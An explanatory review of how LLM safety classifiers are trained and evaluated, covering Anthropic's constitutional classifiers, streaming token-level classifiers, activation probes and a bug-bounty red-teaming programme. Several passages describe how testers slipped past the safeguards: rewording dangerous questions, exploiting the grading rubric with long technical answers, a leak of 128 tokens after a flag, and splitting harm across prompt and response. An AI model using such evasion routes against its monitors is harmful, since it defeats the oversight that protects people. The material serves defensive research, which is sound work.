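Most entries in the permitted half of Anthropic's constitution are a single phrase. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses the word "constitution" for much longer documents, and its constitution for harassment alone is over 300 lines. Anthropic's phrases were enough to tell a language model what to write about. When the policy changes, the team can edit the list and generate new data, whereas OpenAI or Meta would have had to send texts back to annotators.

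### How the rules become labelled examples

The pipeline begins with a *helpful-only model*, which its developer has trained to be helpful but not to refuse, because an ordinary chatbot would decline to write much of the restricted data. The team prompts this model for queries that span the constitution's categories, then has it write restricted and permitted responses.

The paper's only sentence on how the responses relate to the queries is ambiguous, and this relationship matters a great deal for an output classifier. According to the paper, the model generates "harmful and harmless outputs for each synthetically generated input". If every query gets both kinds of response, the data consists of *matched pairs*, in which a permitted and a restricted response share the same query, and the classifier can't predict the label from the query's subject. If each query gets only the kind of response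 that fits its category, the response's label is in effect the query's label. The team withheld some details of the pipeline for security reasons.

Helpful-only models still occasionally refuse requests. A refusal left under a restricted category would teach the classifier that refusing is restricted, so the team uses another language model to find and remove accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues describe this step, along with the removal of off-topic responses, as crucial to data quality. The filter targets "inadvertent" refusals, so the permitted responses can still include deliberate ones, which a classifier needs in order to learn that refusing a restricted request is permitted.

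In the next step, *augmentation*, the team makes altered copies of each example that should keep its meaning. It translates the text into other languages, has a model paraphrase it, changes the instructions that precede the conversation, rewrites prompts in the style of known attempts to get around safeguards, and combines these changes. Because the copies express the same restricted content in many forms, a classifier trained on them should be less likely to rely on any one wording.

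In *automated red teaming*, a helpful-only model invents new attacks on a guarded system, and other language models judge whether the responses are harmful. At first the team added every successful attack to the training data, and the classifiers began to flag harmless prompts. Many of these attacks had produced responses that looked harmful but did not answer the question. The team then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each response with a helpful-only model's answer to the original question, and discarded attacks whose responses had too little in common with it. The team balanced the remaining attacks with a nearly equal number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, these attacks and questions generally made up less than 2% of the training data.

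The value of this material was uncertain even at that size. It improved the prototype classifiers, but the team left it out of the later chemical-weapons classifiers because the innocent questions were too close to the restricted categories and added noise.

Finally, the team adds text that it did not generate from the written categories. Sharma and colleagues collected benign material through outside contractors and used no customer conversations for this step. Anthropic describes this material as a fixed set of harmless queries. The prototype also used Anthropic's existing datasets for training models on human preferences.

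Each kind of example gets its label in a different way, and each can be wrong for a different reason:

| Training example | Where the label comes from | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic restricted response | The restricted category behind it | The model wrote something vague, irrelevant or evasive that the filter missed |
| Synthetic permitted response | The permitted category behind it | The response strayed into restricted detail |
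| Augmented copy | The label of the original | The paraphrase or translation lost the detail that made the original restricted |
| Successful automated attack | Language models' judgement of the response | The judges accepted a response that only resembled an answer |
| Innocent question about a dangerous subject, with its answer | The instruction to write something harmless | The text came too close to a restricted category |
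| Contractors' text | The assumption that all of it is permitted | A restricted passage slipped in |

Sharma and colleagues give no rate for any of these errors. People who checked a sample of GPT-4's labels for WildGuard agreed with 82% of those for response harm, but the Anthropic paper has no equivalent check. It supports its labels indirectly, by showing that classifiers trained on them do well in tests. Language models grade those tests, so an error shared by the writing, filtering and grading models could go unnoticed.

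In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) still train on synthetic data made in this way. For one small classifier, they replaced the pipeline's yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a large classifier, and performance was similar. This result offers little reassurance about the original labels, because the large classifier was itself a constitutional classifier and would probably have learned any systematic mistake in them. The paper lists two future improvements: data that better resembles real traffic, and synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary between permitted and restricted content.

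### Outside use of the method

The company Astroware AI has tried something like the second of those improvements, though only for prompts. Its *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is an openly available input classifier whose constitution has 46 files and 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the constitution lists the legitimate subjects that people are most likely to confuse with it. The generating model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless one together, with the same topic and vocabulary but different intent. Of the 1,259,451 prompts in the final dataset, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to a harmful subcategory, and 17.2% are everyday requests.

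The developers also report that, without guidance, a model writes prompts that are cleaner, more explicit and more uniform than what people type, and that a classifier can learn these features instead of the policy. Models also tend to write longer texts than the instructions ask for. The developers therefore base each synthetic prompt on the style of a real one and ask for shorter texts than they want. The difference in style is less of a problem for responses, because a language model writes them in real use too. Length could still mislead an output classifier if, for example, most of the restricted responses in its training data were long procedures and most of the permitted ones were short.

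### Experiments with the training data

Sharma and colleagues tested several parts of the training method by changing them and retraining. They measured what they call robustness, the share of attacks that a classifier catches at a fixed false-positive rate.

The largest effect they put a number on came from the permitted half of the constitution. The team trained classifiers without any of the synthetic permitted examples but kept the contractors' benign text. Putting the synthetic examples back improved robustness by over 40%. (The text does not say whether this is a relative change or a difference in percentage points.)

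Training on harmless examples helps a classifier catch harmful text because it allows a lower threshold. A classifier trained on few harmless texts about chemistry gives many of them high scores. To keep false positives within the limit, the operator has to raise the threshold, and restricted responses with middling scores then pass. Once the classifier has learned to score the harmless texts low, the operator can lower the threshold again.

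In a further experiment, the team removed the three permitted groups one at a time. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. Harmless chemistry is the group closest to the restricted subjects, but no single group was the most important for both the input and the output classifier. Removing a group presumably also left less training data, which may explain some of the loss, since the team found separately that the amount of data matters.

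In other preliminary tests, the team looked for subjects that a classifier wrongly flagged, added them to the permitted list and trained a new version of the classifier. This reduced false positives. The list therefore includes subjects added because particular classifiers had wrongly flagged them, as well as those that set out the policy.

Three more experiments varied the scale of training:

- The team trained classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same data. Robustness rose consistently with size. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks also narrowed.
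- Classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, improved substantially as the team gave them larger portions of the training data.
- More kinds of augmentation generally helped as well. This experiment used only a quarter of the training text, and the benefit could be smaller with the full amount.

The choice of starting model can also affect how a classifier applies the definition of restricted content. A classifier can start from a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, or from a finished chatbot. The base model gave the best results for both classifiers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's earlier training has already given it a broad definition of harm, which might include every discussion of explosives, and that this interferes with the narrower rule in the constitution. Further training to make the chatbot helpful-only did not solve the problem.

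### Better results on unfamiliar attacks

To test the classifiers on unfamiliar attacks, the team set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques and text changes absent from the augmentation step. The input classifiers did worse on this held-out set than on familiar attacks, as classifiers usually do, but the output classifiers did better.

Sharma and colleagues offer two reasons. The new techniques change the prompt, but the output classifier receives only the response, which may look much like the responses in its training data even when the request is unusual. The held-out attacks were also more likely to impair the guarded model, causing it to write odd or incoherent text. The team thinks such text looks suspicious and is easier for an output classifier to catch.

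The first reason is an advantage of scoring the response. It also means that the set did not test unfamiliar responses, so the result is weak evidence of how the output classifier would handle a kind of restricted response missing from its training data. The second reason raises a doubt about what the classifier has learned, because if it flags a response for being garbled, the answer counts as correct even though the classifier has not recognized restricted content.

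That behaviour may be deliberate. The team instructed an untrained comparison model to flag any response in a cipher, whatever its content, and any response it can't understand. Sharma and colleagues say they aim for their trained classifiers to block such text too. In practice, then, restricted content includes unreadable text as well as the chemistry in the published constitution.

### Grading by rubric

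The training labels come from the constitution. The team used a different definition to decide whether a guarded model's response was harmful enough to count as a failure. They compared the response with what a model without safeguards would have written.

For each test question, the team collects five answers from a helpful-only model. A language model extracts the important technical points from each answer and groups them by topic. It leaves out safety advice, general knowledge and anything already in the question. It then merges the five lists and keeps the topics that appear in most of the answers. These topics form the *rubric*. Another language model gives the response under test one point for each topic it covers.

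The minimum number of topics a response must cover to count as harmful depends on α, the average number that the helpful-only answers cover on their own rubric. In the first round of human testing, the minimum was ⌈α/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. In the later automated tests, it was max(2, ⌈α/4⌉), and another model also had to agree that the response answered the question. On one rubric of 12 topics, the helpful-only answers averaged 9.2, so a response needed five topics under the first rule and would need three under the second.

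The two definitions can give different results for the same text. A response that explains one step in the production of a banned chemical is restricted under the constitution, which covers any conversation on the subject, but it may earn only one point out of 12 under the rubric. The rubric is closer to the idea of uplift because it measures how much specific help a response gives, but it doesn't establish that the help is correct. It is based on another model's answers, so a mistake that appears in most of the five helpful-only answers becomes a topic worth a point.

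Sharma and colleagues found that people testing the system mostly exploited the rubric instead of defeating the classifiers. One weakness was that the rubric does not deduct points for irrelevant material, so a long response full of technical detail can score well by touching many topics.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) helps explain the effect, although it concerns ordinary question-answering. All six judges tended to give higher scores to longer answers to the same question, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74. Yet writers who averaged about 520 characters did no better overall than writers who averaged about 230. Length helped only when the longer answer also covered more of the rubric's points. Rewarding that coverage is right for an exam but a flaw in a test for harmful content, because a response can mention many of the right topics without connecting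 them into anything a person could follow.

Rubrics also sometimes fail to separate general knowledge from help that someone could act on, because many steps in a dangerous process are also part of ordinary laboratory work. Most of the successful reports reworded a dangerous question as a harmless or vaguer one, and the answers earned points for standard techniques. The paper prints two such submissions, which scored 5 and 8 on the 12-topic rubric. The team judged both less useful for causing harm than a helpful-only answer that scored 10.

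If the team is right about those two responses, the classifiers correctly let them through and the grader wrongly counted them as failures. That interpretation favours the system the team built, and it rests on the team's own review of selected reports. Sharma and colleagues accept that grading with the rubric can count harmless responses as harmful and miss harmful ones.

The graders also had practical faults. In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic used a simpler method in which Claude compared each response with one from an unguarded model. Anthropic later found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one of the eight questions. Rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues still graded by rubric and set the pass mark at half the score of an unguarded model.

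## Training a classifier to score a response while it is being written, 2025 to 2026

Each of Anthropic's synthetic responses, like those in the earlier datasets, has one label for the finished text. A service that displays text as the model writes it has to judge the response sooner, from a *prefix*, the part written so far. Suppose a user asks how to make a banned substance and the response opens with "Producing this compound involves several stages". The model may go on to decline, give a general overview that the policy permits, or write out a procedure. These responses deserve different labels, but a classifier that has read only that opening must give them all the same score.

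Developers have to choose whether the correct score for a partial response is the chance that the whole response will turn out restricted, or whether restricted content has already appeared. A classifier trained to predict the outcome can stop a response before any restricted text appears, but it will also stop some responses that would have stayed permitted. A classifier trained to detect restricted text that has already appeared avoids that mistake, but the user may read some of the text before the response is stopped.

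### The final label at every token

Sharma and colleagues build their output classifier by adding a *value head* to a language model. The value head is a linear layer that turns the model's internal activations at each token into one number, the *logit* *z*. The sigmoid function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), converts the logit into a score between 0 and 1, and a logit of zero gives a score of 0.5. The classifier stores its earlier computations, so it can score each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones.

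At every token, the training target is the label *y* of the complete response, which is 1 for restricted and 0 for permitted. For a response of *T* tokens, the loss that training tries to minimize is

loss = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1 … *T*.

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which equals −ln *p*ₜ for a restricted response and −ln(1 − *p*ₜ) for a permitted one. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and λ sets its weight. Sharma and colleagues include L_NTP as *regularization*, a way of keeping a model from fitting its training labels too closely. This term continues to train the classifier on the general language task it learned first.

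The simplest choice for *p*ₜ is the direct score, σ(*z*ₜ). The loss is then lowest when the score for a prefix equals the fraction of training responses with that prefix that are restricted. If half the training responses that start with "Producing this compound involves several stages" go on to give a restricted procedure, the ideal score after those words is 0.5, even though the words themselves are harmless.

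In use, however, the scores are not independent of one another, because one score above the threshold ends the response. Sharma and colleagues therefore also use the *cumulative maximum*, the highest score so far. A permitted response of four tokens shows the difference:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.223 | 1.204 | 0.357 | 1.89 |
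| Cumulative maximum | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | |
| Cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.223 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 2.74 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the system stops this response at token three, so the user never receives token four, where the score drops. That drop still reduces the loss when it is calculated from the direct scores. Using the cumulative maximum removes this reduction, and the loss rises from 1.89 to 2.74. Sharma and colleagues found that training on the cumulative maximum improved performance.

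The cumulative maximum also makes training less stable. Training adjusts the model using the *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if each score changed slightly. Under the cumulative maximum, the loss at token four depends only on the score at token three, so token three gets twice the correction it would get from the direct score, and token four gets none. At the start of training, when the scores are close to arbitrary, the highest score in a restricted response might fall on a comma near the beginning. The loss at every later position would then raise that comma's score, and the tokens that contain the restricted content would get no correction.

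The solution is to change gradually from one score to the other:

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) · σ(*z*ₜ) + ω · max(σ(*z*₁), …, σ(*z*ₜ)).

The weight ω starts at 0, so every token gets its own correction, and rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Halfway through that rise, token four in the example has a score of 0.5, the average of 0.3 and 0.7.

The cumulative maximum still pushes the classifier to give harmless openings high scores. If the response in the example were restricted, its loss under the cumulative maximum would be about 4.63, with 3.91 coming from the first two tokens. Even if those tokens were harmless words such as "Here is", the classifier could remove most of its loss only by scoring them higher.

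### The first unsafe token

Alibaba's Qwen team used a different target for Qwen3Guard. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a generative version for finished text and a streaming version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, which adds a classification head that labels each token. Both are openly available in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and support up to 119 languages and dialects.

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) calls the streaming classifier's task *boundary detection*. The training data marks the earliest token at which the response becomes unsafe. Every prefix that ends before that token is labelled safe, and every longer prefix is labelled unsafe or "controversial". To find the token, the Qwen team samples continuations from different points in the response and has a judge model confirm where the response becomes unsafe. The judge is needed because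 an opening can make harm likely without containing anything harmful itself.

The result depends on which models write the continuations and which one judges them. The labels refer to token positions, and another language model may divide the same text into different tokens. Developers can avoid the search by writing training responses in which they know where the restricted content starts.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's policy. Few examples had that label at first, so the team used models to find more. It split the training data in half and trained two models on each half, varying the proportion of safe to unsafe examples so that one model was strict and the other lenient. Each pair of models then labelled the half it had not seen, and the team marked an example "controversial" if the two disagreed. In a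 second pass, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, helped correct labelling errors.

The report states that doubling the safe examples made a classifier more permissive, but then describes the strict model as the one trained with extra safe examples. One of these descriptions is presumably reversed. Either way, the finished label marks text that two versions of one classifier classified differently, which may not be the text on which real policies differ.

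An operator can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). For prompts, switching from strict to loose mode lowers the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter generative version from 91.4% to 76.0% on the Aegis test set but raises it from 68.8% to 81.3% on OpenAI's. For responses, the choice changes the F1 of the largest streaming version by at most 1.5 percentage points on any of six test sets. The Qwen team averages the generative version's results using whichever mode did better on each test set, but an operator would need labelled examples from its own traffic to know which mode does better there.

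Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response only after two consecutive unsafe predictions. A long response gives a classifier many chances to make a mistake. If a single flag were enough to stop a response, and each token of a permitted response had an independent 0.01% chance of raising a false flag, a 500-token response would be stopped 4.9% of the time. Scores for neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. The two-token rule prevents one odd token from ending a response. It would let the four-token response above finish, because only token three exceeds the threshold.

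### Probes that can leave the opening alone

Cunningham and colleagues kept the full-response label but changed how much each token counts towards the loss. Their classifier is a *probe*, which reads the internal activations of the model it guards. At each token, it multiplies the activations from all the model's layers by learned weights and adds the results to get a logit. The guarded model has already computed the activations, so the probe needs very little extra computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

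During training, the probe's score at each token comes from the average logit over the latest 16 tokens. A two-token average shows the effect on the example above. Scores of 0.7 and 0.3 have logits of +0.85 and −0.85, which average zero, so the averaged score at token four is 0.50. The averaged scores at tokens two and three are 0.14 and 0.43. None reaches 0.6, so the permitted response finishes. In use, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead of the 16-token window, which gives recent tokens more weight and requires storing only one number.

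The loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy at each token, with weights

*w*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(*z̄*ₛ/τ),

where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged logit at token *t*, the sum runs over all the scored tokens *s*, and τ controls how far the weight concentrates on high scores. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1, which makes each weight proportional to the odds of the score. A token with a score of 0.9 therefore counts 81 times as much as one with a score of 0.1. Without averaging, token three in the example would have 75% of the weight, and the first two tokens would have 12% between them.

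Cunningham and colleagues explain the purpose of the weighted loss with two responses that share a harmless prefix, only one of which continues into restricted content. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the prefix. With the weighted loss, the probe can score the prefix low in both responses as long as it scores the restricted continuation high, because the low-scoring prefix then has almost no weight in the restricted response. In the permitted response, any high score would have a large weight and greatly increase the loss. The weights always sum to 1, so the probe is still penalized if it scores an entire restricted response low.

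The team trained the probe on activations from Claude Sonnet 4, using probabilities from a larger classifier as labels. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not help.

The team tested the design on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get restricted answers. None of these people's work had been used in training. The team set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. The probe without averaging or weighting let through the largest number of successful attacks. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. The combination also beat the cumulative maximum and the gradual change to it in a linear probe, but it might not in a full language model, which the comparison did not include. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

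The probe consistently performed worse when it used fewer layers. When it used all of them, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. It almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Anthropic later used such a probe as the first stage of a cascade.

### Forecasts from sampled continuations

Kavumba and colleagues make the prediction explicit in a classifier called StreamGuard. The correct score for a prefix is the average harmfulness of the ways it could continue. For a prompt *x* and a prefix *y*₁ … *y*ₜ, the training target is

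*v*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σ *O*(*x*, prefix + continuation *m*), summed over *m* = 1 … *M*,

where *O* is a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for the completed response. Four models write four continuations each, so *M* is 16. If the judge scores 12 of them as 1 and the other four as 0, the target is 0.75. At the last token there is nothing left to forecast, and the target is the response's own label.

StreamGuard's training target differs from the one in Anthropic's first method, although both methods predict an outcome. Anthropic trained its classifier to predict, from each prefix, the outcome of the one response that prefix came from, so an opening such as "The" had a target of 1 whenever that response was restricted. StreamGuard's target for "The" would be low if most continuations were harmless. If a response opens by promising bomb-making instructions, StreamGuard's target can be high before any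 instructions appear, while a boundary detector would still label the text safe.

The forecast depends on which model writes the continuations. A model that usually refuses would make a dangerous opening look harmless, and one that always complies would make it look worse. In a test of timing, StreamGuard caught 93.8% of restricted responses on time when its continuations came only from one Llama model, and 85.9% when they came only from one Qwen model. An operator's own model may behave differently from both. StreamGuard also learns the standard of harm applied by the judge, which is Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter generative version in strict mode.

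StreamGuard reads the prompt and the prefix. The team sampled continuations only for harmful prompts, because all the restricted responses in its training sets followed such prompts. The classifier was therefore never trained on a restricted response to a harmless prompt, and it could have learned to give a low score to every response to a harmless prompt.

The targets are attached to pieces of text, not to token positions as boundary labels are, so they work for models that divide text differently. Kavumba and colleagues reused them to train classifiers based on Gemma and Qwen models. A Gemma version with 1 billion parameters had an average response F1 of 81.3%, compared with 80.2% for the Llama version of the same size.

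### Segment labels, or none for tokens

*PGuard*, from Alibaba, takes the guarded model's activations as input, as Anthropic's probe does. Its training data divides each exchange into separately labeled segments, and the loss applies only at selected positions near the end of a segment. The classifier can then learn roughly where a response becomes restricted without a label for every token. One variant scores each position by itself. Two others summarize the earlier text, one with running averages and the other with a GRU, a small recurrent network that updates its memory at each token.

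PGuard's separate thresholds for prompts and responses make sense because its developers test it by scoring a prompt once, at the end, and a response repeatedly. Each response has many chances to cross the threshold, so a single threshold that kept false alarms low on prompts could be too low for responses.

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start with a classifier for finished text and argue that its activations already indicate risk at each token. They extract this information with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents activations using a few active features from a much larger set. These features often correspond to recognizable concepts.

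The method needs a collection of exchanges labelled as safe or unsafe, but no labels for tokens. For each feature *j*, the team takes the highest activation in each example and calculates

*s*ⱼ = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

It keeps the features with the highest values, typically 32 of them. To score a token, it multiplies each kept feature's activation by that feature's *s*ⱼ and adds the results. The system stops the response when the score exceeds a threshold.

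Fang and colleagues call NExT-Guard "training-free", but this is true only of adapting the classifier from finished text to streaming. The classifier and the autoencoder must both already be trained. The paper recommends using existing public autoencoders, but describes training one on Qwen3Guard's generative version for its main experiment.

The methods differ most clearly on a response that begins with permitted background and later turns restricted. Suppose a response has 400 tokens and the restricted part starts at token 120:

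| Method | Correct score at token 60 | Correct score at token 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 1, the final label | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Safe | Unsafe or controversial |
| Anthropic's probe | 1, but with little weight if the probe's score is low | 1 |
| StreamGuard | Average harm in sampled continuations | The same average, probably close to 1 |
| PGuard | The segment's label, if token 60 is near its end | The segment's label, if token 200 is near its end |
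| NExT-Guard | None | None |

### Accuracy on whole responses

Most of these classifiers have F1 scores for complete responses, where a flag at any point counts as a verdict of "restricted". The table gives percentages for three of the test collections:

| Classifier and tester | BeaverTails | Aegis2.0 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, published | 85.9 | 82.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, tested by PGuard's developers | 85.1 | 82.7 | 74.6 |
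| StreamGuard 8B, published | 86.6 | 84.5 | 77.8 |
| PGuard with running averages, on Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| PGuard with a GRU, on Qwen3.5-9B | 83.5 | 83.2 | 73.4 |
| NExT-Guard, published | 81.2 | 82.9 | – |
| NExT-Guard, tested by PGuard's developers | 76.6 | 77.9 | 40.4 |

The differences between Qwen3Guard-Stream, StreamGuard and PGuard are small, and some are no larger than the difference between two tests of the same classifier. Across six collections, StreamGuard averages 81.9% and Qwen3Guard-Stream averages 80.4% in strict mode. Reading only prefixes seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, since Qwen3Guard's generative version averages 83.6% on the same six collections when it reads complete responses.

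PGuard performs better with a memory of earlier text. On eight collections, the GRU variant with Qwen3.5-9B averages 86.0%, while the variant that scores each position alone averages 79.5%. Qwen3Guard-Stream averages 83.0% and raises fewer false alarms than PGuard. On two collections designed to expose needless refusals, Qwen3Guard-Stream flags 0.45% of responses, while the PGuard variants flag between 4.2% and 7.1%.

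NExT-Guard's results are harder to trust. Fang and colleagues report an average response F1 of 84.3%, 7.3 points above the best streaming competitor. The whole lead comes from one of three collections, SafeRLHF, where NExT-Guard scored 88.8% and no other classifier exceeded 63.7%. On the other two it averaged about 82%, slightly below Qwen3Guard-Stream with 4 billion parameters. Results from other tests named SafeRLHF are also inconsistent. Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B scored 64.6% in its published results and 93.0% in the PGuard comparison, so the testers must have used different examples or labels.

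When the PGuard developers tested NExT-Guard, it averaged 63.4% on responses and flagged 44% of the permitted responses in the two collections that test for needless refusals. They applied it to Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, whereas Fang and colleagues' main experiment used a dedicated safety classifier. They also had to choose the settings because no official ones were available. On the three collections that Fang and colleagues used, the average was 78%, a much smaller drop. The failures were mostly on the other collections, especially XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones.

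Anthropic's results are for attacks, so there are no F1 scores to compare. Sharma and colleagues' complete system, which included an input classifier, blocked over 95% of a large set of attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%.

### Flags that come early, late or never

F1 for a complete response depends on whether a flag appears, not when. In the 400-token example, a flag at token 60 prevents the user from seeing any restricted text, a flag at token 130 lets through the first few words of it, and a flag at token 400 comes after the user has read everything. Each counts as a correct detection. Cunningham and colleagues' tests have the same limitation. The researchers grade the harmfulness of the entire response but count an attack as blocked if the classifier flags it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

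Kavumba and colleagues measured timing on 813 unsafe responses from Qwen's own test collection, in which annotators had marked the sentence where each response became unsafe. A flag was on time if it came by the end of that sentence:

| Classifier | On time | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard scored better, mostly because it missed fewer responses. But the test is of little use for judging performance on restricted content that begins late, because the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of the responses. It also doesn't penalise flags that come too early. The collection contains no safe responses, so a program that flagged every response at its second token would get a perfect score.

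StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of the permitted responses in XSTest, and Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 4.6%, so StreamGuard's advantage did not come from flagging everything. Kavumba and colleagues also trained StreamGuard to predict the highest of the 16 continuation scores instead of their average. This raised on-time flags to 95.1%, but it also raised false positives to 6.8%. Using the lowest score reduced false positives to 4.1% and on-time flags to 82.5%.

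PGuard's developers report that, of the unsafe responses it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. These figures exclude the unsafe responses it missed. They also don't account for where the restricted text began, so a flag 10% of the way through could be prompt, premature or late. The developers scored every token for this analysis but recommend scoring less often in practice.

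Fang and colleagues compared the classifiers' first flags with the onset of unsafe content in 300 responses, chosen because the unsafe part was easy to locate. Human annotators marked the tokens that contained explicitly harmful content. NExT-Guard's first flags were distributed much like the annotated onsets. Qwen3Guard-Stream and another streaming classifier, SCM-7B, tended to flag responses earlier, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreaction to individual words.

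The similarity between the distributions is weaker evidence than it appears, because NExT-Guard could flag one response too early and another too late, and the two errors would cancel out in the overall pattern. It is also doubtful that Qwen3Guard-Stream flags early because it reacts to isolated words. Such a classifier should do badly on harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, yet Qwen3Guard-Stream was among the best on the PGuard developers' collections of these requests. Some early flags may be correct predictions from the prompt and the opening words. An early flag withholds only some permitted background if the response later turns restricted, but it is an error if the response would have stayed permitted. Any measure of early flags therefore has to include both kinds of response.

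### What the user sees before a stop

When a service displays each token immediately, the user sees everything written before the system stops the response. Some of that text may be permitted background, and some may be the beginning of the restricted content. How much restricted text the user sees depends on how quickly the classifier's score rises after that content begins and on several delays in the surrounding system.

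Averaging a probe's logits over several tokens delays detection. If the logit jumps from −4 to +4 when restricted content begins, a 16-token average takes eight tokens to reach zero. With the moving average that Anthropic uses in practice, the delay depends on how quickly the average discounts older tokens. The two-token rule adds a delay of at least one token. PGuard can score only every tenth token to reduce computation, so up to nine more tokens may appear before the next check.

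The classifier's own computing time need not add much delay. Kavumba and colleagues measured between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, and even the slowest case took slightly less time than Llama 3 8B needed to produce a token. Once StreamGuard or Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a response, the service can usually stop it before another token appears.

Errors elsewhere in the system can cause much larger leaks. During Anthropic's first bug-bounty programme for its constitutional classifiers, one participant appeared to have found a way round them that worked on every question. The classifier had flagged the responses, but a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag, enough for a substantial paragraph. No improvement to the classifier would have prevented this leak.

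A service can also hold back the latest tokens until the classifier has checked the text after them. At 50 tokens per second, a buffer of 20 tokens delays the display by 0.4 seconds and hides the start of the restricted content if the classifier flags it within 20 tokens. The right buffer length depends on the type of content, because ten tokens can contain an entire home address, while the first ten tokens of a long chemical procedure are unlikely to help anyone.

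## Whether the classifier should see the prompt as well as the response, 2025 to January 2026

Anthropic's 2025 output classifier reads only the response, whereas StreamGuard also reads the prompt. By January 2026, Anthropic had switched to classifiers that read both. Its published tests support the change, but the results are based on a small number of failures.

### Arguments for and against showing the prompt

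An output-only classifier gives the same response the same score whatever the prompt says, even if the user claims to be a toxicologist or explains at length why the request is innocent. This suits a policy that treats the text itself as the danger, since a working production method for a banned chemical is equally useful whoever asked for it. The classifier also can't infer the response's label from the prompt, and it usually has much less text to process.

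Some responses, however, can be understood only alongside the prompt. "Double the amount and leave it overnight" could be advice about bread dough or a step in making a weapon. An output-only classifier gives the sentence the same score in both cases, so it must block both or allow both. An attacker could also get the model to make a restricted response look harmless on its own.

Sharma and colleagues tried to cover this gap by adding an input classifier, which they trained to block prompts that would lead to such responses. But neither classifier sees the whole exchange, so a restricted exchange gets through if the prompt and the response each look acceptable separately.

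### Tests of separate input and output classifiers

Anthropic first tested a prototype of this two-classifier system in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find faults. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants looked for a single method that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it earned at least half the rubric score of an average answer from a helpful-only model.

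Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many answers passed, and $95,000 in total. The participants knew how the system worked. For most of the programme, they could submit a second time after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get. The team estimates that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). This estimate relies partly on the participants' own reports and may be too high.

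None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions, and nine had passing answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. More than 30 reports had a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four had one to the hardest.

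The prototype achieved this while refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team had deliberately put robustness ahead of usability. A threshold that strict also blocks many attacks that a usable system would let through, so the bounty provides little evidence of how a product would have performed.

To measure what each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the queries from the bounty and ran them through four versions of the system:

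| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| Model with safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Model with safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the helpful-only model gave few passing answers, probably because participants had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the classifiers. For every 1,000 queries, about 140 attacks got past safety training. The input classifier stopped about 120 of them, and the output classifier stopped 15 of the remaining 20. The team did not test the output classifier without the input classifier. It would have caught at least those 15 and might have caught most of the 140, so the table doesn't show which classifier matters more.

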